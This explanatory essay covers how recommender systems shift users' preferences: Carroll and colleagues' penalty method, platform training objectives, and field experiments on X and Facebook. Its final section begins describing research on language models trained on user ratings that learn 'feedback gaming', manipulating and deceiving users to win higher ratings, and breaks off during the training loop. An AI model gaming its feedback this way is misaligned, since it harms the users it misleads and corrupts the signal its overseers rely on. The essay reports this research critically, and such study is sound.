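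## Predicting and penalising changes in users' preferences

The seven-week experiment on X measured a feed's effects on people who had already used it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell (2022) argue that a platform should estimate such effects before it releases a recommender. The platform first uses its records to predict how the new recommender would change users' preferences. It then measures how far the predicted changes differ from changes it has some reason to trust, and can train the recommender to keep that difference small.

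### Predicting preferences from past choices

A platform records each slate (a list of items offered together) it has shown a user and the item the user chose from it. The platform has to infer the user's preferences, which aren't in these records.

Carroll and colleagues represent an item as a vector x and a user's preferences as a vector u. The item's value to the user is the dot product u · x. In their simulation both vectors are directions on a circle, so the value is the cosine of the angle between them. The value is 1 for an item that matches the user's taste exactly, 0 for one at right angles to it and −1 for one in the opposite direction.

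To get from choices to preferences, they need a choice model, a rule for how preferences produce choices. They assume a standard one, the conditional logit model:

probability of choosing x ∝ (share of x in the slate) × e^(β u · x)

The number β measures how reliably the user picks what they value most. Suppose half the items in a slate match the user's taste and the other half are at right angles to it. The user then picks a matching item 73% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 4.

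Without such an assumption, the same choices fit different preferences. Suppose a slate contains two opposite kinds of item, and a user picks the first kind 88% of the time. The user's taste may match the first kind exactly while their choices are erratic (β = 1), or their taste may lie 60 degrees away while their choices are more consistent (β = 2). More varied slates would help distinguish these cases, but the user's taste may also change from one slate to the next, and the method has to use the same choices to learn how it changes. Carroll and colleagues therefore fix the choice model in advance. Earlier simulations, including those of Krueger and colleagues and of Kasirzadeh and Evans, assumed much more, namely the complete rules for how preferences change.

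The assumption is still strong. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) cites evidence that people often choose mindlessly or short-sightedly, against what they actually want. Under the logit model, someone who keeps watching clickbait and regrets it counts as liking clickbait.

Once the choice model is fixed, a neural network learns the rest:

1. The network takes a user's slates and choices up to some point and outputs a probability distribution over the user's preferences at the next step.
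2. The choice model converts this into a probability for each item in the next slate.
3. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the item the user actually chose.

To forecast the effect of a new policy, the platform starts from a user's real history and uses the policy to pick a slate. The platform then draws the user's choice from the predicted probabilities, adds the slate and the choice to the history, and repeats. Averaging many runs gives the expected path of the user's preferences. The forecast can go wrong if the new policy creates histories unlike any in the records, so the method works best when the records come from many policies.

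Earlier recommenders have already changed existing users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore train one more network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and another to simulate how those preferences would have developed with a different recommender from the start.

### Safe shifts and the penalty

Ordinary engagement measures put no value on a change in preferences, good or bad. Carroll and colleagues do not try to define which changes are bad. They name a few that they trust, called safe shifts, and flag any policy whose effects differ greatly from these. They use two:

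- *Initial preferences.* The user's preferences stay as they were at the start. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal "very crude".
- *Natural preference shifts.* The user's preferences develop as they would have under random recommendations.

The distance between a policy's effects and a safe shift is the answer to a question about the items the user chose under that policy: how much more are they worth by the preferences the policy produced than by the safe ones? In symbols,

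D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

where xₜ is the item chosen at step t, uₜ is the user's preferences under the policy, vₜ is the safe preferences, and E is the average over chance. Take a user who started at 130° on the circle, whose taste the feed has moved to 270°, and who now picks an item at 270°. The item is worth 1 by the user's present taste and −0.77 by the original one, so this step adds 1.77 to the distance from initial preferences. If the user had stayed at 130° and picked an item there, it would have added nothing.

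The penalised objective is engagement minus a multiple of each distance. Since each distance contains engagement as its first term, the objective simplifies to maximising

Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ + ν₁(xₜ · u₀) + ν₂(xₜ · nₜ)]

Here u₀ stands for the user's initial preferences, nₜ for the preferences they would have under random recommendations, and ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. Carroll and colleagues gave the three terms equal weight. If random recommendations would have moved the example user's preferences to 80°, the recommender's reward for the item at 270° is 1 − 0.77 − 0.98 = −0.75. If the user's preferences are still at 130° and they pick an item there, the reward is 1 + 1 + 0.64 = 2.64.

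Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalised objective still partly rewards engagement gained by changing the user, so it weakens the incentive to change them without removing it. But it also discourages shifts that are side effects, because the distance doesn't depend on why the shift happened.

### The simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. These preferences all started near 130° and then changed according to a rule adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose their preferences for convenience. Users expect future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and drift towards preferences that would make them enjoy such slates more. A feed can therefore pull users towards one kind of content by showing a lot of it.

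How reliably users choose, measured by β, depends on where they are on the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. A user near 270° nearly always picks the items they value most, which brings the recommender more engagement. This is a precise version of Russell's claim that predictable users are worth more. The claim holds here partly because every user must choose something from every slate, so nobody can be predictable by never clicking.

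The records consisted of 10,000 interaction histories, each ten steps long. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 of them and tested it on the rest. It predicted users' next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules. It still predicted preferences well when the choice model was moderately wrong, but larger errors in the model made the results worse. Such errors also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a platform can observe, so the platform would have some warning.

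The researchers then trained four recommenders directly on the simulated users, two with γ = 0 and two with γ = 0.99. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, measured by each of the three sets of preferences. The combined score is the sum of these three values, apart from rounding.

| Items valued by | Myopic | RL | Penalised myopic | Penalised RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
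| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined score | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised RL recommender got the most engagement by driving users away from 130° and concentrating them around 270°. Judged by users' original preferences, the items they chose had roughly no value. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction but less far. With the penalty, the RL recommender kept users' preferences much closer to the safe shifts.

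The penalty lowered engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is less than the plain myopic recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would have a reason to set the penalty low.

The penalty worked less well at a short horizon, because a myopic recommender does not account for how today's recommendations will change the user's preferences tomorrow. Unlike MONA, this remedy needs a long horizon to be fully effective.

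The last column gives the "distance" from initial preferences under penalised RL as −0.93, because the chosen items were worth 6.21 by users' initial preferences but only 5.28 by their current ones. The objective has no term for how far preferences have moved. It rewards the recommender for showing items that suit the user's old taste, even when that taste has changed. Such a feed would seem out of date to someone whose interests had changed for reasons of their own.

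### Training on the learned user model

Training an unpenalised RL recommender on a real platform's users would expose them to the harm the platform wants to avoid. So Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on the learned user model alone, then tested them on the true simulated users. The combined score was 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it.

A platform would not know these true scores either, and would have to rely on the learned model's estimates of them:

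| RL recommender | True combined score | Learned model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on simulated users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on simulated users, with penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on learned model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on learned model, with penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The estimates correctly place both penalised recommenders well above both unpenalised ones. But the model rated the worst recommender more than twice as good as it was, and it put the two penalised recommenders in the wrong order. The model would be good enough to reject a grossly manipulative policy, but perhaps not to choose between two versions of similar quality, which is the decision engineers usually face.

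The records also suited the method. Half of the histories came from a recommender that showed the full range of content 80% of the time, which is close to the random recommendations used as a baseline. Few companies are likely to have much data of that kind, because recommending content at random makes a service worse.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they built this environment so that manipulation would raise the recommender's reward. They put a region of unusually predictable users on the circle and gave the recommender a way to move people there. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can detect and reduce a shift when one occurs, but it provides no evidence about how often real recommenders cause one.

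### Is a random feed neutral?

Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would compare a policy's effects with the preferences of a user who could take in all the available content and fully control how their own tastes developed. Nobody can do that, so they use random slates instead, which at least remove the recommender's choices.

A random feed still influences people. In the simulation, it also moved users away from 130°, towards the other peak in β. On a real service, a random feed would mostly show whatever kind of item creators upload most, and what they upload depends partly on what earlier recommenders promoted. Without a recommender, people find things by searching, following critics and asking friends, rather than at random. A shift that matches the one under random recommendations is therefore free of the new policy's influence, but it isn't necessarily the one the user would have chosen.

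The penalty also discourages welcome change. If a feed introduces someone to jazz and they come to love it, the formula penalises the change as if the feed had manipulated their taste. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback. They say that no list of safe shifts is likely to be complete, so the method will penalise some harmless policies. They also say they do not want a system that tries to keep preferences fixed.

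Such a penalty may have a large downside, because people often don't know what they like until they have tried it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models a consumer who starts with uncertain beliefs about her own tastes and revises them after each experience. Some patterns of consumption show her what she values, while others leave her mistakes uncorrected. If that is right, a user's initial preferences may be partly wrong guesses, and penalising departures from them would preserve the errors. Whoever sets the weights in the formula has to decide whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count for more, which is an ethical question.

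### Work with real users' data

Carroll and colleagues designed the method to need only slates and choices, so a platform could apply it to its own records. Outside researchers would struggle to apply it. According to *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (2023), existing datasets lack the sequence of recommendations each user received along with their responses, so researchers can't identify how past recommendations affected preferences.

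Later studies of real data resemble parts of the procedure but do not penalise shifts. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Netflix, came closest to the first step by fitting a choice model to the company's viewing data. The model separates a title's appeal from the extra viewing that comes from recommending it, and allows what people watch to depend on their current state. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023) presents a method that detected changes in the kinds of books people chose, so that recommendations could keep up with them.

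*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) is more relevant to the concern behind the second step. It analysed more than 50,000 users of Amazon's book recommendations with a measure called Barrier-to-Exit, which estimates how hard it is for users to change their preferences. The barrier rose over time. However, the calculation selects an unrepresentative sample of users, so the result may not hold for Amazon's customers in general.

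Other researchers now test recommenders on users simulated by language models. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a profile drawn from a real person's history, which the model revises during the simulation. These users could in principle replace the learned model in the first step, but they are weakest at predicting how preferences change, which is what the procedure most needs. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, say that current simulated users respond realistically in the short term but fail to capture fatigue and shifting preferences, and offer a simulator with psychological states that change over time. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) leaves lasting preference changes to future work, but notes that they matter especially when a simulator is used to train policies that influence users over time.

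### Tastes that need repeated exposure

A service can also do harm by failing to change people's tastes. Samsun Knight, who teaches marketing at the University of Toronto, published a model of this in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in 2026. In the model, people enjoy a style more as they become familiar with it, until they start to tire of it.

Knight, in *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, asks what would have happened to hip-hop if an algorithm had controlled music discovery in 1978. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disco fans finish 50% of disco tracks and 20% of their first hip-hop tracks, but would finish 70% of hip-hop tracks after hearing thirty. An algorithm that tests ten hip-hop tracks would drop the genre. Its prediction about the next track would be accurate, but the listeners would never acquire a taste they would have enjoyed more.

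Knight describes two ways for this to happen. In one, the platform accounts for the effects of familiarity but judges results over weeks or months, while tastes develop over years. In the other, it mistakes familiarity for quality, so it treats high engagement with a style it has promoted heavily as evidence that the style is good and promotes it further. Its predictions can become arbitrarily accurate because its own recommendations produce the behaviour it predicts. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium. *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes a version called straddling, in which the algorithm alternates between a mediocre item and a good one that it has shown until the user is sick of it. The algorithm never learns that resting the good item would restore the user's enjoyment.

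Because of these errors, a less accurate recommender can serve listeners better. Its mistaken recommendations give listeners a break from familiar items and expose them to unfamiliar ones. In the model, which Knight also ran through 1,000 simulated trials, listeners' long-run welfare rises and then falls as prediction errors increase.

Knight recommends that platforms treat familiarity as a result of their own past recommendations, which is much the same idea as Carroll and colleagues' step of predicting how a policy will change preferences. But Carroll and colleagues' penalty would make the hip-hop problem worse if it were based on initial preferences, since the first hip-hop tracks would count as poor matches for the listener's original taste however much the listener came to enjoy them. A penalty based on the random baseline would do less damage, because a random feed would include some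 hip-hop.

Knight's model is not backed by data from real listeners. Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, notes that it does not show that Spotify or Netflix is making its service stale. She also reports that in company tests on millions of Spotify users, a new podcast recommender raised the discovery of new shows by up to 14.3%. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (2026) reports an experiment at a large video-streaming service in which a recommender designed to arouse curiosity increased engagement. None of these tests followed people long enough to see whether they grew tired of what they already liked. Knight's paper proposes comparing algorithmic playlists with human-curated ones and tracking how people respond to different amounts of exposure. Dolan points out that observing a complete cycle of familiarity and boredom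 would take years, longer than technology companies are usually willing to run an experiment.

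## Feeds in use: what has been measured on real users

Platforms rarely track a user's tastes for years, but some have published how they train their recommenders. Their papers show which systems are rewarded for what a user does later, and so could raise their reward by influencing it.

### What companies train feeds to maximise

Facebook's notification system, which came up in the forum debate about Russell's argument, is a well-documented case of a company replacing a myopic system with a far-sighted one. The old system predicted how likely a notification was to get a click or lead to a "meaningful interaction", and combined the predictions into a weighted score such as

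score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(meaningful interaction)

Facebook scored notifications and sent the ones with high scores. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains that the score did not account for effects that appear long after the decision, or separate what a notification causes from what the person would have done anyway.

The new system uses deep Q-learning. For each notification, it estimates the total future reward from sending it, Q(send), and from not sending it, Q(drop). It sends the notification if Q(send) exceeds Q(drop) by a large enough margin. The reward is based on the person's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent.

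The gap between Q(send) and Q(drop) estimates how much the notification changes what the person does afterwards, so training selects these notifications for their influence on behaviour. That doesn't mean they change what people want, since a reminder may just bring someone back to a photograph they would have liked to see.

In a live test, the new system at first performed as well as the old one, and soon did better as it retrained each day on data it had generated. Facebook then adopted it for certain types of notification. A second version, for people who manage Facebook pages, learned from several weeks of data and identified managers who would stay active if notified.

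Facebook's engineers also built a tool that checks whether a problem suits reinforcement learning, partly by looking for a feature of the state that the system's actions affect and that also predicts reward. *Horizon* notes that without such a feature, the system only needs to estimate the return of each action separately. This check is close to a search for an instrumental control incentive, except that the engineers want to find one. The feature could be harmless, such as the number of notifications a person has already received that day. But if it measured political interest, the same check would reveal an incentive to change that interest.

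YouTube tried a recommender with a longer horizon on its homepage. The reasons Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) give in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* include avoiding clickbait and giving up some engagement now to find out what interests a user. Their reward is the degree of engagement, and they focus on a horizon of one session.

A homepage shows many videos at once, and there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 videos from 1,000, far too many to evaluate separately. The system therefore estimates a long-term value for each video and weights it by the probability that the user picks it from those shown. In the live experiment, the system estimated how much engagement would follow each video if the existing recommender made all later choices. This raised engagement significantly compared with recommendations that considered only immediate engagement.

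Even this limited planning could favour changing a user. Showing a provocative item once and matched items from then on is worth 4.61 discounted clicks at γ = 0.9 in the earlier example of moderate and extreme users, compared with 4.0 for matched items throughout. But that example assumes that one provocative item turns 30% of moderates extreme. If it turned only one in a thousand, the feed would lose 0.2 clicks by showing it and gain about 0.006 over the remaining 19 items of a twenty-item session. When tastes change this slowly, a session is too short for the feed to make up the lost clicks.

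Later systems have generally not optimised for rewards further in the future. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent systems, such as OneRec from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, use reinforcement learning to make recommendations agree with a ranking model's scores rather than to maximise long-term reward.

Matveev and colleagues' music recommender counts later rewards as well as immediate ones. A like earns 1 and listening to a whole track earns 0.1. The discount factor is γ = 0.9 per track, so a like thirty tracks later counts about 4% as much as one now. The recommender can simulate a listener's future responses to several candidate tracks and pick the one with the highest predicted return. The researchers tested it on recorded data, not on live listeners.

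A company can still pursue long-term results when its feed ranks posts by immediate engagement. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes. It also reports that platforms test alternative rankings on live users to find those that best retain them. These tests form an outer loop, run by people, that can reward effects the ranking model doesn't count.

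### Switching the algorithm off and on

Some early evidence that recommendations change people came from laboratory experiments published in 2013. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed participants television programmes or jokes with manipulated ratings, which they presented as a recommender's predictions of the participants' own ratings. Participants then gave ratings closer to the manipulated ones. This is an example of anchoring, the tendency to shift a judgement towards a number one has just seen. The experiments show that a recommendation can affect how much people say they enjoyed something, but not that it changes their taste for long.

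Around the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. The political content these users saw changed substantially, and they used the platforms less. According to a summary by Gauthier and his co-authors, the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Reshared posts "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions", according to the title of a companion study listed in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. The experiment described earlier, which reduced like-minded content on Facebook, also found no effect on attitudes.

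These null results are strong evidence that Facebook's algorithm was not keeping people in extreme positions that they would soon have left without it. They are weaker evidence about what the algorithm had done in earlier years. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its feed after the election to limit misinformation about voter fraud, so the comparison group did not have the usual algorithm for part of the study. Their criticism concerns the study's findings on misinformation, but the emergency changes might also have reduced any difference in political effects.

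Gauthier and three co-authors ran their 2023 experiment on X without the company's involvement. They paid users to keep to either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About a quarter had used the chronological feed beforehand and the rest the algorithmic one, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off. The table gives the changes in percentage points, compared with people who kept their original feed.

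| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 (not significant) |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 (not significant) |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 | −0.8 (not significant) |
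| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 (not significant) |

When the researchers combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. That would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. About 15% of participants said they had not mostly kept to their assigned feed, so the effect on those who did was probably somewhat larger. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off measurably changed affective polarisation or party identification.

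The researchers explain the asymmetry partly by whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative content and led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts stayed in their feeds after they switched the algorithm off. If something similar happens on Facebook, an experiment that switches off its algorithm would miss effects that had already taken hold. But the experiment on X randomised only the feed people were assigned, so the two groups differed from the start. People who were already using the chronological feed had rejected the default, and they may respond to an algorithm differently from those who had accepted it.

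X's feed moved average opinion in one direction without measurably increasing hostility between the parties. This also fits Russell's account poorly, because he expects a feed to push each user towards the nearest extreme, which would tend to drive left and right apart. The results are easier to explain if the feed promotes conservative posts to everyone.

### Hostile and toxic posts

Replacing a whole feed changes many things at once, so other researchers have studied particular kinds of post. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

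The algorithm selected more emotional tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side. Reading its selection made users feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose, so its predictions of engagement were a poor guide to what they said they wanted. Users reported their reactions to each tweet as they went, so the audit measured momentary feelings and not lasting changes.

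The accounts people choose to follow also affect what they see. Milli and colleagues cite studies of YouTube which found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites. Because some people seek out such channels, a correlation between using a platform and watching extreme videos can't show how much of the viewing is due to the algorithm and how much to users' own choices.

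A 2024 experiment on X randomly assigned users to have hostile posts moved up or down in their feeds. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that the researchers reranked the feeds of 1,256 American users without needing the platform's cooperation. Participants felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the opposing party after a week with fewer hostile posts, and 2.48 degrees colder after a week with more.

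According to Tech Policy Press' *Algorithms shift polarization why does policy still miss the real problem*, 74% of participants noticed no impact on their experience. The article also argues that such shifts in polarization would become substantial across millions of users over months or years. That is possible, but one week of data can't show whether the effect accumulates, levels off or fades as people get used to the feed.

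*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Rafael Jiménez-Durán, Jesse McCrosky and Mateusz Stalinski (forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*), measured how much platforms gain from toxic posts. A browser extension hid toxic content from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms, consumed less content and saw fewer advertisements. They spent some of the time they saved on social media that the extension did not cover. In a separate survey experiment, toxic content made people curious, which increased their engagement.

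A platform that earns money from advertising therefore has a reason to tolerate toxic posts, whether or not they change users. Users who saw less toxic content also wrote less of it, so the posts did affect behaviour. Because users see each other's posts, removing toxic content from a whole platform could have a larger effect than an experiment on scattered individuals can measure.

### Provocative posts on X

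*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026), the study behind Stanford HAI's report on outrage, compared what people value with what X shows them. The 715 American participants, recruited in September and October 2024, ranked their values using a standard psychological scale of 19 values, including tradition, caring and preservation of nature. A browser extension collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds, and a language model estimated which values each post expressed.

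For each participant, the researchers calculated a rank correlation between the participant's own values and those in a set of posts. A correlation of 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly, and −1 that they were opposite. Posts from accounts people followed had an average correlation of 0.30. For the values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts, the average was −0.15. The results differed by party:

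| Values compared with the user's own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values promoted by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values promoted by the algorithm, in a replication | −0.20 | 0.04 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but their replies did not follow this pattern. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users, particularly Democrats, reply to posts to argue with them. The algorithm treats these replies as a sign of interest and shows more such posts, which attract more replies.

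Twitter's weights make it plausible that its algorithm ranked infuriating posts above posts that users were more likely to like. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but according to code that Twitter published in 2023, the algorithm gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Suppose a user has a 40% chance of liking a friend's post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the post scores 0.40 + 0.135, or about 0.54. A post that infuriates the user, with a 2% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, scores 0.02 + 0.81 = 0.83 and ranks higher.

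The study did not test this loop, though the researchers note that their evidence is consistent with it. They say others need to test the mechanism causally, with larger samples. Their data on users' own engagement covered 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the figures in the bottom row of the table are based on about 65 replies. X may have changed the weights between publishing the code in 2023 and the study in 2024.

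Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave some support for the loop after the study appeared. He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to people seeing ragebait (posts that provoke angry responses). 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports him saying that X had since given predicted replies a fifteenfold boost when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He did not say how X measured the reduction.

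If Bier is right, the simpler explanation of extreme content applies here. X's feed promoted infuriating posts because they got immediate replies, and the company reduced them by changing how much those replies counted, without needing to shorten the horizon. The loop also doesn't require anyone's values to change, since a user may reply angrily for a year and still hold the same values.

### Did training select feeds for changing people?

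The field experiments compare people who used different feeds, which is a good way to find out whether a feed influences its users. Showing that training selected the feed for that influence would require knowing what feed the same training would have produced if users could not change. None of the experiments includes a feed trained that way.

In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved political opinions by 0.12. The results would be the same under either of two explanations. People may have used X more because the feed showed them posts they reacted to, with their opinions moving as a side effect. Or people with more conservative opinions may use X more, and training may have favoured whatever made users more conservative.

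The toxicity experiment comes closer to showing selection for influence, because it shows that toxic posts raise engagement. But a myopic feed would promote them for that reason alone. Researchers would need to find posts that a feed promotes even though they reduce engagement at first. The simulated news feed did this when it showed right-wing items to left-wing users.

Null results do not settle whether feeds change people to raise their reward either. The 2020 experiments measured political attitudes, but a feed's reward rises just as much when someone becomes devoted to football or starts checking the app every hour. Facebook's notification system is the best public evidence of training that rewards a lasting effect on people, and the papers on it report users' activity but not their opinions or tastes.

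A platform could investigate much further with records it already has or could easily collect:

- **Training settings.** The reward and discount factor would show how far ahead a system counts engagement. For a system that counts only the next click, the remaining suspect would be the outer loop.
- **Randomised recommendations.** Facebook's notification system deliberately varied some of its decisions so that it could learn from them. Records of this kind would show whether a particular item changes what people click on weeks later. Surveys of the same people could help to show whether their opinions had changed too.
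- **Retrained versions.** Engineers could train one recommender with full credit for later clicks and another without credit for clicks that came from changed preferences. If the two recommended different items, that would be direct evidence of selection. The second version requires a causal model of users, with all the difficulties that path-specific objectives have.
- **Past product tests.** A company could survey users in each test and compare the versions it launched with those it rejected. If two versions got the same immediate engagement, but the company tended to launch the one that changed users more because more of them came back, its outer loop would be selecting for influence.

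The last of these is possible without access to a model's internal workings, but it takes many tests because a typical ranking change probably has a very small effect on anyone's opinions.

### What creators learn from the ranking

A feed can also change its environment without changing any reader's mind. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary published in November, argues that ranking rewards some messages and people who post learn "what travels", which over time changes the supply of posts available to everyone. David Clementson, who studies communication at the University of Georgia, thinks this could explain why experiments find mixed effects on readers even if the wider effect on public information is serious.

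His argument exposes a limit of experiments that assign feeds to individuals. Suppose ranking by engagement has taught politicians to write more insults. People with a chronological feed still see the insults, because they follow the same politicians as everyone else. The experiment compares two ways of ordering the same posts, so it can't measure how ranking has changed the posts themselves. Measuring that effect would require changing the ranking for a whole community of writers and readers, or changing how much reach individual creators get for different kinds of post.

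*Social media rewards politicians for negative partisan attacks, study finds* (Petrova, 2026) describes an analysis of millions of posts by members of the US Congress. Attacks on the other party got far more engagement than posts about legislative achievements. Politicians could learn from this reward to attack more, but the analysis doesn't show that they did. Some would attack their opponents anyway, and an attack may get attention because of the event that prompted it.

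In the toxicity experiment, people who saw fewer toxic posts also wrote fewer, which is causal evidence for a related effect. However, they may have been imitating or answering what they saw, and they could do either without noticing which posts the algorithm rewards. *Ranking for Engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, presents a theoretical model in which giving likes and shares more weight in the ranking increases engagement on the platform but also increases misinformation and polarisation.

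A feed's reward can rise when creators change, as well as when readers do, because creators may learn to make posts that get more clicks. A system that learns from one click at a time isn't rewarded for this effect, and even a session-long horizon is too short for a creator to see the results of one post and write another. A company's outer loop might not select for it either, because both versions in a product test usually draw on the same supply of posts. Creators may therefore change a lot even though no stage of training selected for that change.

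### What users can correct

On 13 October 2026, Meta announced controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. Language models interpret the descriptions, and Meta says recommendations can change within the same session. Trattner (2026) explains in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that the system combines these instructions with its existing signals about the user instead of treating them as final.

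Meta had already introduced similar controls on its other services. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* reports that Instagram tested the feature on short videos in October 2025 and extended it to the main feed in 2026. Users can see and edit a list of topics the system infers they like. Instagram explains that its ranking systems represent posts as coordinates, with similar posts close together. People could not interpret these coordinates, but a language model can now describe a cluster of posts in ordinary words, such as "men's fashion".

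Such controls address the mistake that the study of X identified. Someone who argues with infuriating posts can now say that they don't want more of them. Trattner, who researches news recommenders, gives the example of a person who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing material about the illness. Watch time alone can't show whether someone finished a video because they enjoyed it, were afraid or wanted to check a claim, but the person can explain why they watched.

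Some evidence suggests that people can use controls of this kind. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people who set weights on the values they wanted their feeds to express. The resulting feeds matched their personal values and differed substantially from feeds ranked by engagement. The experiments did not establish whether people would keep using the controls, or still like the results after several months.

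It is less clear how long an instruction lasts when the user's behaviour contradicts it. If a system counts a request for fewer disaster videos as one signal among many, watching enough of those videos could eventually outweigh it. Watching could also undo a reset of Instagram's recommendations, because the system immediately starts learning from the user's behaviour again. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that requests on Threads, another Meta service, expire after three days. That suits someone following a football tournament better than someone trying to avoid a subject permanently.

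Trattner proposes that an explicit request to remove a topic should hold for a stated period unless the user changes it, and that outsiders should test whether removed topics come back. European Union law requires less. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms must explain the main parameters of their recommenders, and very large platforms must also offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. Voluntary EU guidelines for protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects.

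The controls would have other limits even if every instruction were permanent. They change which topics a person sees but not the reward that the company trains the feed to maximise. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* points out that users can't ask for fewer advertisements. The controls also do nothing for people who never open the settings, and do little to change what creators have learned to post. Ranking posts by what people say they want can also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues reranked tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed contained less anger and partisanship, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

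The controls also cannot easily undo a change in the user. If a feed has gradually made someone interested in celebrity feuds, they will probably use the controls to ask for more, and that request will accurately reflect what they now want.

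## Language models trained on simulated users' ratings

A chatbot has more ways than a feed to influence the people who supply its reward, because it writes its own replies and can fit each one to the person reading it, while a feed chooses among posts that other people have written. Developers have mostly trained language models on ratings from paid annotators, but they have reasons to switch to their users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect, track customer satisfaction, and let a model adapt to each user. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the effects of such training, with language models playing the users.

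Williams and colleagues were concerned about gameable feedback, meaning ratings that a model can raise by misleading or harming the person who gives them. People may rate a reply highly because it flatters them, because its bad consequences come later, or because they can't see what the model did. The researchers call exploiting such ratings "feedback gaming". They avoid the word "tampering" because the model exploits weaknesses a user already has and doesn't need to change the user's preferences or values.

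### The training loop

Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024 after safety training. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model talked with simulated users, and each conversation began from a different prompt.
2. A second language model took the user's perspective and rated each reply from 1 to 10.
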